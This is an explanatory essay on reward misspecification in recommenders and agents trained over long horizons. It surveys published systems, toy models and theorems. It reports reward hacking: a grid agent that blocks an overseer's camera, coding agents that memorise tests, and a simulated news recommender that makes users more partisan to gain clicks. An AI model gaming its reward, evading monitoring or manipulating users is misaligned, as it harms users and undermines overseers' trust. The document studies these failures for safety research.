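# Reward misspecification in systems trained on long-run outcomes instead of the next step

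## What changes when a system is trained on a whole conversation instead of the next click?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a learning system is trained to increase and what its designers or users want. An online shop wants customers to find things they will be glad to have bought. That is hard to measure, so the shop trains its recommender system (the program that picks which products each visitor sees) to collect clicks, which are easy to count. Engineers have mostly trained these systems to predict which item a visitor will click next, given what the visitor has done so far. A growing body of work trains over longer stretches instead, such as a whole conversation or a series of visits, because much of what matters to a person shows up late. This training can find strategies that pay off only after several steps. Some of these strategies are what the designers hoped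 for, but if the reward is slightly wrong, others will raise the score while failing or even harming the user.

The difference is easiest to see in a conversational recommender, which asks questions and suggests items over several turns. Suppose someone asks for a film to watch tonight. At each turn, the system either asks a question ("Do you mind subtitles?") or shows a title, and it earns one point each time the person clicks on a title.

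### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions, has standard terms for this situation. The *state* is everything the system has to go on at a given turn, which here means the conversation so far and whatever the company has on file about the user. The *action* is the question or the title. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far, and training changes this rule. The *reward* is the number the system receives after each action, here 1 for a click and 0 for anything else. Clicks only stand in for what the designers or users want (the *true objective*, such as a film the person enjoys), so the click count is a *proxy reward*.

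The *return* is the sum of rewards over a sequence, with later rewards possibly counting for less. For a conversation that ends at turn T, the return from turn t onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

where r is the reward at each turn and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step it lies in the future. With γ at 0, everything after the first term vanishes. With γ at 0.9, a click ten turns away still counts for about 35% of a click now, and with γ at 0.999 it counts for 99%. The *horizon* is how many future steps count when training judges an action. The end of the conversation puts a hard limit on it, and the discount factor a soft one.

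### Three things to train for

One way to build a recommender system is to predict the next click. Engineers fit a model to logs of past sessions to estimate how likely users are to click each item, then show the item with the highest estimate. A chatbot can similarly be trained to predict the next word or utterance in transcripts of people recommending films to each other.

Another way to train a system on immediate results is to have it try actions, observe the rewards, and learn which action brings the most immediate reward. This is *myopic training*, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If the system can only show titles and the only reward is a click, it picks the same title as an accurate click predictor would. The two methods differ once the system can also ask questions. A click predictor doesn't score questions, whereas myopic training values a question at whatever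 reward it earns on that turn, which is zero if only clicks are rewarded.

Or one can maximise the return of the whole session. A common method is to learn, for each state s and action a, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the system takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best such estimate satisfies

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)\,\right]$$

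An action's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the state it leads to. Asking about subtitles earns no immediate reward, but if the answer makes a good suggestion more likely at the next turn, the question's value includes part of that later reward. Anything else that makes later reward easier to get gains value in the same way, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

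### A published system and its numbers

*Unified Conversational Recommendation Policy Learning via Graph-based Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes UNICORN, a recommender trained on whole conversations. The user starts by naming one attribute they want, such as the colour of a dress. At each turn the system either asks about another attribute or presents a list of ten items, and the user accepts or rejects. The conversation ends when the list contains the right item or after 15 turns.

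The user is a program, because training by trial and error takes thousands of conversations (10,000 in this case) and few companies would put customers through that many bad ones. The researchers built each *simulated user* from a record of a real person interacting with an item. The simulated user looks only for that item, and says yes to any attribute the item has and no to any other.

The rewards are as follows, with a discount factor of 0.999.

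| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts a recommended item | 1 |
| The user rejects the recommended items | −0.1 |
| The user accepts an attribute the system asks about | 0.01 |
| The user rejects an attribute the system asks about | −0.1 |
| The conversation hits the turn limit | −0.3 |

These values are conventions that Deng and colleagues took from earlier systems to keep comparisons fair. The penalty for a failed suggestion is a tenth of the reward for a success, but nobody measured how bad a failure is for a person to get that ratio. The 0.01 for a well-chosen question is reward shaping, an extra reward meant to guide learning. Fourteen accepted questions add up to only 0.14, far less than the reward for one accepted item.

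We can also use the table to work out what myopic training would do. Let p be the chance that the list contains the right item and q the chance that the user says yes to the next question. Recommending then has an expected immediate reward of 1.1p − 0.1, and asking has 0.11q − 0.1, so a myopic policy recommends whenever p is more than a tenth of q. If the user has a 50% chance of saying yes, the system would skip the question and recommend even when the list has only a 6% chance of containing the right item.

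Suppose that p is 0.2, q is 0.5, and either answer to the question would raise the chance of a hit at the next turn to 0.6. Recommending now brings 0.12 on average and asking brings −0.045, so the myopic choice is to recommend. Over two turns, however, asking and then recommending brings about 0.52, while recommending twice, with the chance of a hit staying at 0.2, brings about 0.22.

One of the methods that Deng and colleagues compared with UNICORN, Abs Greedy, never asks questions and only recommends items until it succeeds or runs out of turns. It does relatively well in the first few turns, when it may get lucky, and then falls behind. On data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, it found the right item within 15 turns in 27.3% of conversations, compared with 60.2% for UNICORN. UNICORN also has a much richer model of how users, items and attributes relate, so the comparison doesn't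 isolate the effect of training on a longer horizon. Still, the pattern over turns is what one would expect if asking questions early leads to better recommendations later.

The simulated user is the weak part of the set-up. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Reformulating Conversational Recommender Systems as Tri-Phase Offline Policy Learning*, object that researchers usually train and test on the same simulator, so the policy has in effect already seen the rules it is tested on, and that the simulated preferences never change. They tested UNICORN against a simulated user whose tastes depend partly on personal history and shift during the conversation. Its success rate on Yelp business listings was 28.8%, compared with the 52.0% that Deng and colleagues had reported on a version of the same data with their own simulator. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain some of this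 large gap.

Fixed preferences also rule out *preference shifts*, which are changes in what a user wants caused at least partly by what the system showed. If the simulated user wants the same dress from the first turn to the last, no policy can learn to benefit from such a shift. Finding no manipulation in this kind of simulator therefore doesn't show whether the same training would lead a system to manipulate people whose tastes do change.

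UNICORN also differs from the film recommender in that a success ends the conversation and delay reduces the reward. A recommender that earns a point per click has no such endpoint. Apart from the discount, the tenth click adds as much reward as the first, so a user who finds the right film at turn two and leaves produces less reward than one who is still clicking at turn twelve.

### Why designers want the long view

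Click prediction favours films whose titles promise more than they deliver, because it counts the click but not the viewer's later disappointment. It also gives no credit for asking a useful question. Chatbots trained to predict the next utterance have a similar problem, which Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2023) call "short-sighted" in *User Simulator Assisted Open-ended Conversational Recommendation System*. These chatbots learn to produce plausible replies, including bland goodbyes, without regard to where the conversation is going. The researchers took a recommender trained this way and trained it further with rewards summed over five-turn conversations with a simulated user. The share of conversations in which it suggested at least one film the user liked rose from 26.7% to 50.5%, but it also drifted towards stock phrases that satisfied the reward for being informative.

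Satisfaction may take days to show. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019), from Tsinghua University and the retailer JD.com, is the standard early attempt to train for it. Their system, FeedRec, recommends products in an endless scroll. Its reward is a weighted sum of clicks (weight 1), how far the visitor scrolls (0.005) and how soon the visitor comes back (0.005), with a discount factor of 0.9. They trained versions on each of the three measures separately and on all three together, and compared them with a version that only ranks items by the likelihood of the next click.

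| What the system was trained on | Clicks per session | Items viewed per session | Days until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 2.51 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| Clicks over time | 2.62 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| Scrolling depth | 2.82 | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| Speed of return | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| All three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.9 |

Compared with the next-click version, keeping clicks as the reward over a longer span raised clicks by about 4%, while rewarding a quick return raised them by 48%. Taken at face value, this is odd, because a policy that really maximised clicks per session could not get fewer of them than a policy trained on something else. The gap may arise partly because the discount makes late clicks count for little, and partly because clicks are rare (about two per session in the data) and so give a learner little to learn from. The figures are also estimates that Zou and colleagues computed by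 reweighting old logs, without running these policies on live visitors. I would not rely on the exact sizes, but the table suggests that the choice of reward can matter much more than the length of time over which it is counted.

Zou and colleagues assume that satisfied people come back sooner. Many do. People also come back out of habit, or because yesterday's search failed.

Better planning within a conversation seems to help too. *SAPIENT* (Du, Peng and Ning, 2024) uses a planner to simulate many possible continuations of each training conversation, then trains the recommender on the one with the highest return. On Yelp, this system found the right item in 62.2% of conversations, against 52.8% for the best rival and 52.0% for the same system without the planner. The gains were largest on the two datasets with long conversations. Several of the earlier systems that the paper describes as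 prone to myopic choices, including UNICORN, already trained on the discounted return but lacked look-ahead. The result therefore concerns how well a system maximizes its return, not how long the horizon should be.

### Language models and the meaning of "multi-turn"

The newest recommenders and shopping assistants are large language models, and Alibaba's *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of training one on whole sessions. A second language model plays a shopper who is deliberately vague at first and reveals a requirement only when the assistant asks about it. The assistant can search, open product pages, ask questions and finally buy, in up to 40 steps during testing. The reward comes only at the end, so a clarifying question gets credit only through the purchase that follows.

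Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its rate of fully correct purchases in these dialogues rose from 6.5% to 35.5%. Most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's successful sessions, which alone raised the rate to 29.3%, compared with 22.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Sparse, late rewards are hard to learn from, so it helps to start with imitation.

Some systems trained on multi-turn conversations are still rewarded one turn at a time. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) trains a film recommender over five turns with a simulated user. The share of cases with the right film in the recommender's top ten rises from 16.1% at the first turn to 27.3% at the fifth. But the reward at each turn is computed from that turn's list and reasoning, and the published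 objective contains no sum over later turns. The system learns to use feedback, but the objective doesn't reward it for actions that make later turns go better.

*Rank-GRPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2025), a project involving Netflix, trains a model on dialogues that are already over. The model writes one ranked list, and the "sequence" is that list, from the top item to the bottom. *ChatShopBuddy* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a shopping agent to handle a single request well, with a reward that checks basic correctness before giving any credit for good presentation or efficient tool use. Both are sensible training goals, but neither gives the model a reason to influence what the user will say three turns later, because training doesn't include those later turns.

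Evaluation is also moving towards whole sessions. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark with a catalogue of 3.28 million products, treats shopping dialogue as deciding when to clarify, search, verify or recommend. It scores individual replies, the course of the session and early exits.

### The wrong quantity or the wrong span

A recommender can behave badly because its reward measures the wrong quantity, or because it measures the right quantity over too short a span. People tend to call the reward short-sighted in both cases, but only the first is reward misspecification. An example is rewarding clicks when the point was to help the user find a good film. In the second case, the system is rewarded for whether the user found a good film, but only at the current turn, so asking a question never seems worthwhile. This is a fault in the horizon, and a longer horizon can fix it.

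In ShopSimulator, Wang and colleagues compare two rewards that are both given at the end of a session, so the horizon cannot explain any difference in their results. The loose reward averages over the shopper's requirements, while the strict one multiplies the scores for each kind of requirement. If the assistant buys a coat of the right category and price, with all four requested attributes but in the wrong size, the loose reward gives it five sixths of full marks and the strict reward gives it nothing. With reinforcement learning alone, the strict reward produced fully correct purchases in 22.3% of dialogues and the loose one in 18.6%. Wang and colleagues say the strict reward wins across the board, which is a bit too strong, because the two came out level on this measure when the assistant also had a profile of the shopper (28.3% and 28.4%).

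Some cases, such as clickbait, are hard to classify. The fault could be in the quantity being rewarded, because a click isn't enjoyment, or in the span over which it is counted, because the annoyance comes later. A useful test is to ask what the best-scoring policy would do if the same reward were counted over the whole period that matters. If misled users give up and leave, they stop clicking, so a recommender trained on the whole session will learn to avoid misleading them, and the fault was in the span. If they keep clicking in search of the film they were promised, the misleading title will score even higher over the longer period, and the fault was in the quantity.

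This second outcome would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring high on the proxy through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. In the extreme case, the result is a *degenerate policy*, which scores well but no longer does the intended task. The film recommender that earns a point per click and learns one turn at a time uses a flawed proxy and learns over too short a span. Training it on the whole conversation fixes the span, but the recommender is still rewarded for clicks and can now use every remaining turn to collect them.

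## Why can a longer horizon turn a small error in the reward into bad behaviour?

In a simplified version of the recommender example, the system can show one of two kinds of item at each turn. One is a useful item, which the user clicks with probability 0.5 and is glad to have found. The other is a provoking item, such as a video about who ruined the user's favourite series. The user clicks with probability 0.1 on each of the first three showings of a provoking item. By then the user cares about the quarrel, and the probability is 0.9 from the fourth showing on. The system earns one point for either kind of click, but to the user a useful click is worth +1 and a provoking click −1.

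Over a conversation of T turns, with T at least 3, a policy that always shows useful items gets 0.5T clicks on average. A policy that always shows provoking items gets a total of 0.3 clicks over the first three turns and 0.9 on each later turn, for a total of 0.3 + 0.9(T − 3).

| Turns | Clicks, useful policy | Clicks, provoking policy | Value to the user, useful policy | Value to the user, provoking policy |
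|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.9 | +3.5 | −3.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | +5.0 | −6.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.6 | +10.0 | −15.6 |

The two policies earn the same number of clicks over six turns. The useful policy earns more over shorter horizons, and the provoking policy earns more over longer ones. Mixing the two kinds of item doesn't earn more clicks than the better of the two policies. Each of the first three provoking items shown earns 0.4 fewer clicks than a useful item would, and each later one earns 0.4 more, so a system that has already shown three gets the most clicks by showing provoking items until the end.

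Every row of the table uses the same reward, one point per click, but the policy that earns the most reward changes once the horizon passes six turns. In a seven-turn conversation, switching to provoking items gains the system only 0.4 clicks and reduces the value to the user by 7.4 points. Training that maximises clicks will still lead the system to switch, because the reward doesn't include the user's loss.

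### Where the threshold comes from

The same flip happens in a conversation with no fixed end, where the discount factor γ sets the horizon. The useful policy then has a return of 0.5/(1 − γ). The provoking policy earns 0.1 at each of the first three turns and 0.9 from then on, which adds up to

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) + \frac{0.9\,\gamma^3}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.1+0.8\,\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the larger of the two when 0.1 + 0.8γ³ exceeds 0.5, which happens when the discount factor γ is above about 0.79. The systems in the previous section were trained with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.999, both above this threshold.

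The threshold depends on how many unrewarding turns remain. If the user has already seen two provoking items, perhaps on another site, only one unrewarding turn remains and the switch comes at a discount factor of 0.5. If the user has seen three, the provoking item is more likely to get the next click, so even a system that considers only the next click will show it.

A longer horizon can change the best choice even when nothing is wrong with the reward. For example, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small decision problem with a sound reward, in which one branch gives a little reward immediately and the other gives a lot later. The best choice changes at a discount factor of 0.5. A long horizon is meant to let later rewards affect the choice in this way. The film recommender learns both to ask about subtitles and to show a third provoking video because each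 leads to more reward later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version. In their setting, a person can be in one of two states of mind, and a particular action by the system moves them from the first to the second. Suppose the system's best long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than without it. Then for some long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person, because any reward lost in making the change is finite and the gain keeps accumulating. The theorem assumes that the change is certain and irreversible, and that the system's reward comes from the person as they are at each moment, as clicks do. The two-item example has the same structure, with 0.9 clicks per turn after the change and 0.5 without it.

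*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind project, reports a similar flip in a simulation. An agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box dropping in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera with a box. The researchers computed the best policy for different horizons, and added a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful. When they made the overseer's forecasts noisy, agents with very short horizons failed the task, those with somewhat longer horizons did it as intended, and those with the longest horizons blocked the camera.

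Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that achieving the result requires at least two of the steps together. Blocking the camera brings no reward by itself, and the first three provoking videos bring little or no reward, so someone reviewing the conversation one turn at a time might mistake the videos for clumsy recommendations.

### How much can a small error cost?

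A standard result bounds the difference between a policy π's true return, J(π), and its proxy return, Ĵ(π). Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most e for every state and action. With a discount factor of γ, the returns can then differ by at most e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third and so on, which sums to at most e/(1 − γ).

Now let π\* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. What the designers lose by training on the proxy is

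$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The first and last brackets are each the difference between one policy's returns under the two rewards, so each is at most e/(1 − γ). The middle one is zero or negative because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this argument for systems that train on an imperfect model of their surroundings, and a wrong reward is a special case.

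Moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by ten, but it also makes the horizon ten times longer, so there is ten times as much reward to collect. The loss per step is at most 2e at any horizon. If the reward is off by no more than a hundredth of a click everywhere, training on it loses at most two hundredths of a click per step, however far ahead the system plans.

So a long horizon doesn't amplify an error that is small everywhere, but the error has to be small even in states the system has never been in. In the example, the expected reward for a useful item is exactly right. It is too high by 0.2 for each of the first three provoking items, and by 1.8 for each later one (0.9 clicks instead of a value of −0.9). The bound uses the largest error, 1.8, which at a discount factor of 0.9 gives a maximum loss of 36. The actual loss is about 11.8. A policy with a short horizon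 shows only useful items, so it never encounters the error. The longer horizon makes it worthwhile to reach the states where the error is largest, and the provoking policy spends 73% of its discounted turns there at the same discount factor.

This matters because designers judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some existing policy visits, such as the system already in use. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the existing one. They argue that a cap like e doesn't describe practice, because in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

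That definition fits the two-item example. Suppose the existing recommender shows a provoking item at random one turn in ten, and the discount factor is 0.9. The correlation between the proxy and the value to the user is then about 0.5. Most people who evaluate metrics professionally would call that promising. Under the existing recommender, only about 1% of turns, weighted by the discount factor, involve a provoking item shown to someone already hooked. Training on clicks raises that share to 73%.

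Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true return. The bound weakens as the new policy visits states that the old one rarely visited, and it weakens faster when the correlation is low. The proof assumes that the new policy visits only states that the old one also visited. Keeping the new policy's individual choices close to the old one's does not ensure that it visits similar states, because small changes add up over a long horizon. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the original ended with the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

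If a simulated user reacts differently from real people, the simulator's predictions drift further from reality with every turn, so the loss per step grows with the horizon, unlike the loss from an error in the reward. Under Lobel and Parr's exact bound, if a simulator gets the next state wrong one time in a hundred, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to 8% of the maximum at a discount factor of 0.9, and by up to 50% at 0.99.

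*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a safe horizon from this. Suppose the error rate is the same, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designers can tolerate a wrong ranking unless one policy is better by more than one click in the simulator and the other is better by more than one click in reality. The guarantee then holds for an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of up to 11 turns. Recommenders trained on simulated users would face this problem even if the reward were perfect.

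### When can one reward stand in for another?

A stronger aim than bounding the loss is to find a proxy for which any improvement is at least no worse by the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such proxies exist. It defines a pair of rewards as *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one higher, but it never reverses their order.

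Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. The proxy still ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

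This holds only if the robot makes a fixed choice. If it can also choose at random, the pair of reward functions is hackable. For example, one policy always cleans just the kitchen, which is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Another cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing, which is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner and 1/3 under the proxy. The first policy is better for the owner, but the second scores higher on the proxy.

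Skalse and colleagues show that this trick works in general. Their first theorem states that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The result survives if one looks only at policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only at policies that hardly ever randomise. A second theorem is kinder. For any finite list of policies, every reward has at least one unhackable stand-in that isn't just the same ranking again. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition: the list must be varied enough that the policies' visits to states and actions don't all lie along one line.)

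The theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that every state is reachable. A short horizon can break the last assumption. In a conversation of three turns or fewer, the two-item recommender can never reach the point where provoking items get clicked. Clicks and the user's value then rank all policies identically, since both fall with every provoking item shown. At four turns the pair becomes hackable, because four provoking items get 1.2 clicks and give the user a value of −1.2, while three provoking items and one useful item get 0.8 clicks and give a value of +0.2. Yet the policy that gets the most clicks still shows only useful items until the horizon passes six turns.

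So between four and six turns, the reward is hackable but a perfect optimiser doesn't hack it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their definition counts any reversed pair, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to encounter it. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true one, which do little harm because training on the proxy doesn't favour them. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't establish how likely a given recommender is to go wrong. I think people who cite it as proof that reward hacking is inevitable are reading too much into it.

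### What happens as training goes on

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, examines the course of training. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here it predicts that training on a proxy reward will first raise the true return and later lower it.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a list of numbers that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each list is a point in a space, and the achievable points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return is how far it lies in that direction. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this improves both returns at first. Once the policy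 reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest, which may lower the true return. The direction changes again at each new face, and each change may have the same effect.

In this picture, designers who know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ also know when to stop training. They should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow (or, more exactly, the length of the part that affects how policies rank). Up to that point, the return under any true reward within angle θ of the proxy cannot have fallen. This guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, a way to compute how often a policy visits them, and a correct θ. If the designers' θ is smaller than the actual angle, the rule can fail completely.

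Karwowski and colleagues tried this on 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, rewards and training settings. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment, because it is designed for the worst true reward that θ allows.

The researchers also varied the discount factor by itself, which is the closest they came to directly testing whether longer horizons make matters worse. Longer horizons did go with bigger falls in true return, but the correlation was only 0.07. Going from no foresight to full foresight increased the average fall by about 0.7% of the full range of true return. However, the rewards were drawn at random, so few of these environments would contain anything like a user who becomes profitable after three wasted turns.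 The result suggests that a long horizon is not dangerous in itself, but becomes dangerous when the states with the largest errors are also profitable and take several steps to reach.

Studies of long tasks can look like stronger evidence than they are. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, and compared the code's pass rate on tests the agents could see with its pass rate on hidden tests that combined the same features. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Some of the gap came from deliberate cheating, such as a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but some may have arisen because large programs are hard to get right. The study also varied the size of the job, not the horizon over which the agents were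 trained, and size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

### Why it often doesn't happen

The best available strategy can still be hard to find. Suppose that the two-item recommender has one adjustable setting, the probability of showing a provoking item at any turn, and that training moves it in whichever direction raises expected clicks over ten turns. One more provoking item increases total clicks only if at least three of the other nine items are also provoking. When the probability is below about 29%, this is less likely than not, so training lowers the probability to zero. Above 29%, training raises it to 100%. A system that starts by imitating decent shop assistants would therefore end up showing only useful items, even though the provoking policy gets 32% more clicks. A system that starts by choosing between the two items with equal probability would end up showing only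 provoking ones.

Trial and error runs into the same obstacle. If the system experiments by showing provoking items only 5% of the time, about one in a thousand ten-turn conversations will contain at least four of them. That would be about ten of UNICORN's 10,000 training conversations, and each would provide only a little evidence of the higher click rate.

Raising the discount factor doesn't remove the difficulty of planning far ahead. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) tested a method in which a network learns which states tend to follow which in order to reach distant goals. The method mostly failed on long tasks. Even with the discount factor raised from 0.99 to 0.999, it did worse than a rival that planned through intermediate waypoints at 0.99. This may be because the larger factor gives distant states more weight, which makes it harder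 for the network to tell near goals from far ones. A high discount factor in the training code is therefore weak evidence that a system can plan that far ahead. Poor planning protects against reward errors that a system can exploit only by planning far ahead, but this protection weakens as planners improve. A recommender trained with a planner, like SAPIENT, would not need to find four provoking items by chance.

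A long horizon can also discourage bad behaviour. Suppose that each provoking item from the fourth on has a 2% chance of making the user leave for good. In a conversation with no fixed end, the useful policy is now best for discount factors below about 0.82, the provoking policy is best between 0.82 and 0.97, and the useful policy is best again above 0.97, where losing years of clicks outweighs the extra clicks gained early on. If the chance of leaving is 5%, the provoking policy is not best at any discount factor. Another toy problem in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* follows the same pattern, with one choice best at very small and very large discount factors and the other best in between.

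Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which later reduces the user's trust in the system, and report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that a longer horizon lets the system learn kinds of influence that take many steps and gives slow influence time to increase the reward, but also makes delayed harms count against the total. Which effect is strongest depends on the case, so no horizon is safe in every case.

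A delayed loss deters the system only if it lowers the reward within the horizon. In a conversation that ends after ten turns, the provoking policy still gets more clicks (5.7 against 5.0) even if each later provoking item has a 5% chance of driving the user away, because most of the lost clicks would have come after the tenth turn. In longer conversations of fixed length, the system gets the most clicks by saving the provoking items for the end. Counting later visits as well would correct this for users who leave, but not for users who are worse off and keep coming back.

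## What have recommenders trained on long-run engagement learned to do?

The best-documented case is a simulated news recommender that learned to make its users more partisan because more partisan users clicked more often. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built the simulation to see whether a standard learning method would find this strategy by itself. They call it *user tampering*, changing a user's preferences or opinions to make later reward easier to get. Dialogue systems have learned cruder tricks, such as padding their replies and asking needless questions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users, and in some of the simulations, much of the result was built into the assumptions.

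### How changing the user can pay

The usual description of a recommender's state covers past recommendations and clicks, but not what the user thinks. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this gap with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

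They therefore add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests and opinions that affect a user's clicks but don't appear in the record. They draw the result as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's choices and rewards. In this diagram a recommendation can affect reward by two routes:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → hidden preferences → later click → later reward

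Designers want a recommender to earn its reward by showing people what they already want to read. If what people read can change what they want to read, the system can also earn reward by changing their preferences. That reward comes at least one step later, so myopic training, which counts only the immediate reward, doesn't reinforce this behavior.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can influence the user's hidden preferences in a way that would raise its expected reward. The arrows alone don't guarantee this. In the two-item example, the hidden preference is how much the user cares about the quarrel, and making the user care raises the expected reward only in conversations of more than six turns.

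A trained system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from what the same training would produce if recommendations could not affect preferences. This definition is useful because it separates what a system could learn from what it did learn, but it is broad, so someone still has to judge which differences matter. A music service that introduces someone to jazz because she will enjoy it for years meets the definition. A system might also meet it only because its training runs happened to differ in a state it almost never visits.

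Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this is not reward tampering, even though the user's reaction determines the system's reward. A system tampers with its reward function when it changes how outcomes turn into points, for instance by altering a stored setting so that each click counts double. Here, a click is worth one point both before and after the system influences the user. The system has changed how likely the user is to click, so the user is part of its environment.

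The distinction matters because most of the remedies researchers had proposed for reward tampering don't carry over. They require that the hidden quantity at stake has no effect on what the system later observes, but here that quantity is the user's preferences, which affect every click in the record. Deleting the clicks would remove this effect but leave the system with nothing to learn from. Rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts could work in principle. That model would have to track changes that arise on their own, such as a new interest in politics, while ignoring changes that the recommender caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as unsolved.

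### Thirty recommendations

In the experiment, the system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.999. Each training episode uses a user picked at random from five types, which differ in how likely the user initially is to click on each source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
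|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, seeing a post from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more partisan, but centrists don't change. It multiplies a left-wing or right-wing user's chance of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, until that chance reaches a maximum of 0.75.

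The system's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many clicks each source has received; it has no access to the probabilities or the type of user. That gives just under two million possible states, few enough for a computer to keep a separate value estimate for every action in every state. This is *tabular* Q-learning, the simplest way to learn the values Q(s, a). Commercial systems mostly use neural networks to estimate these values, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular method because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might have converged to a harmless policy even where tampering earned more reward.

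They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the episode, and the responses revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often than at the start. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists mostly got centrist posts throughout.

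The system learned the same strategy, with small variations, each time the researchers retrained it. It also used the strategy with four types of user that were not in its training, including an extreme left-winger and an extreme right-winger.

### How much did the simulation assume?

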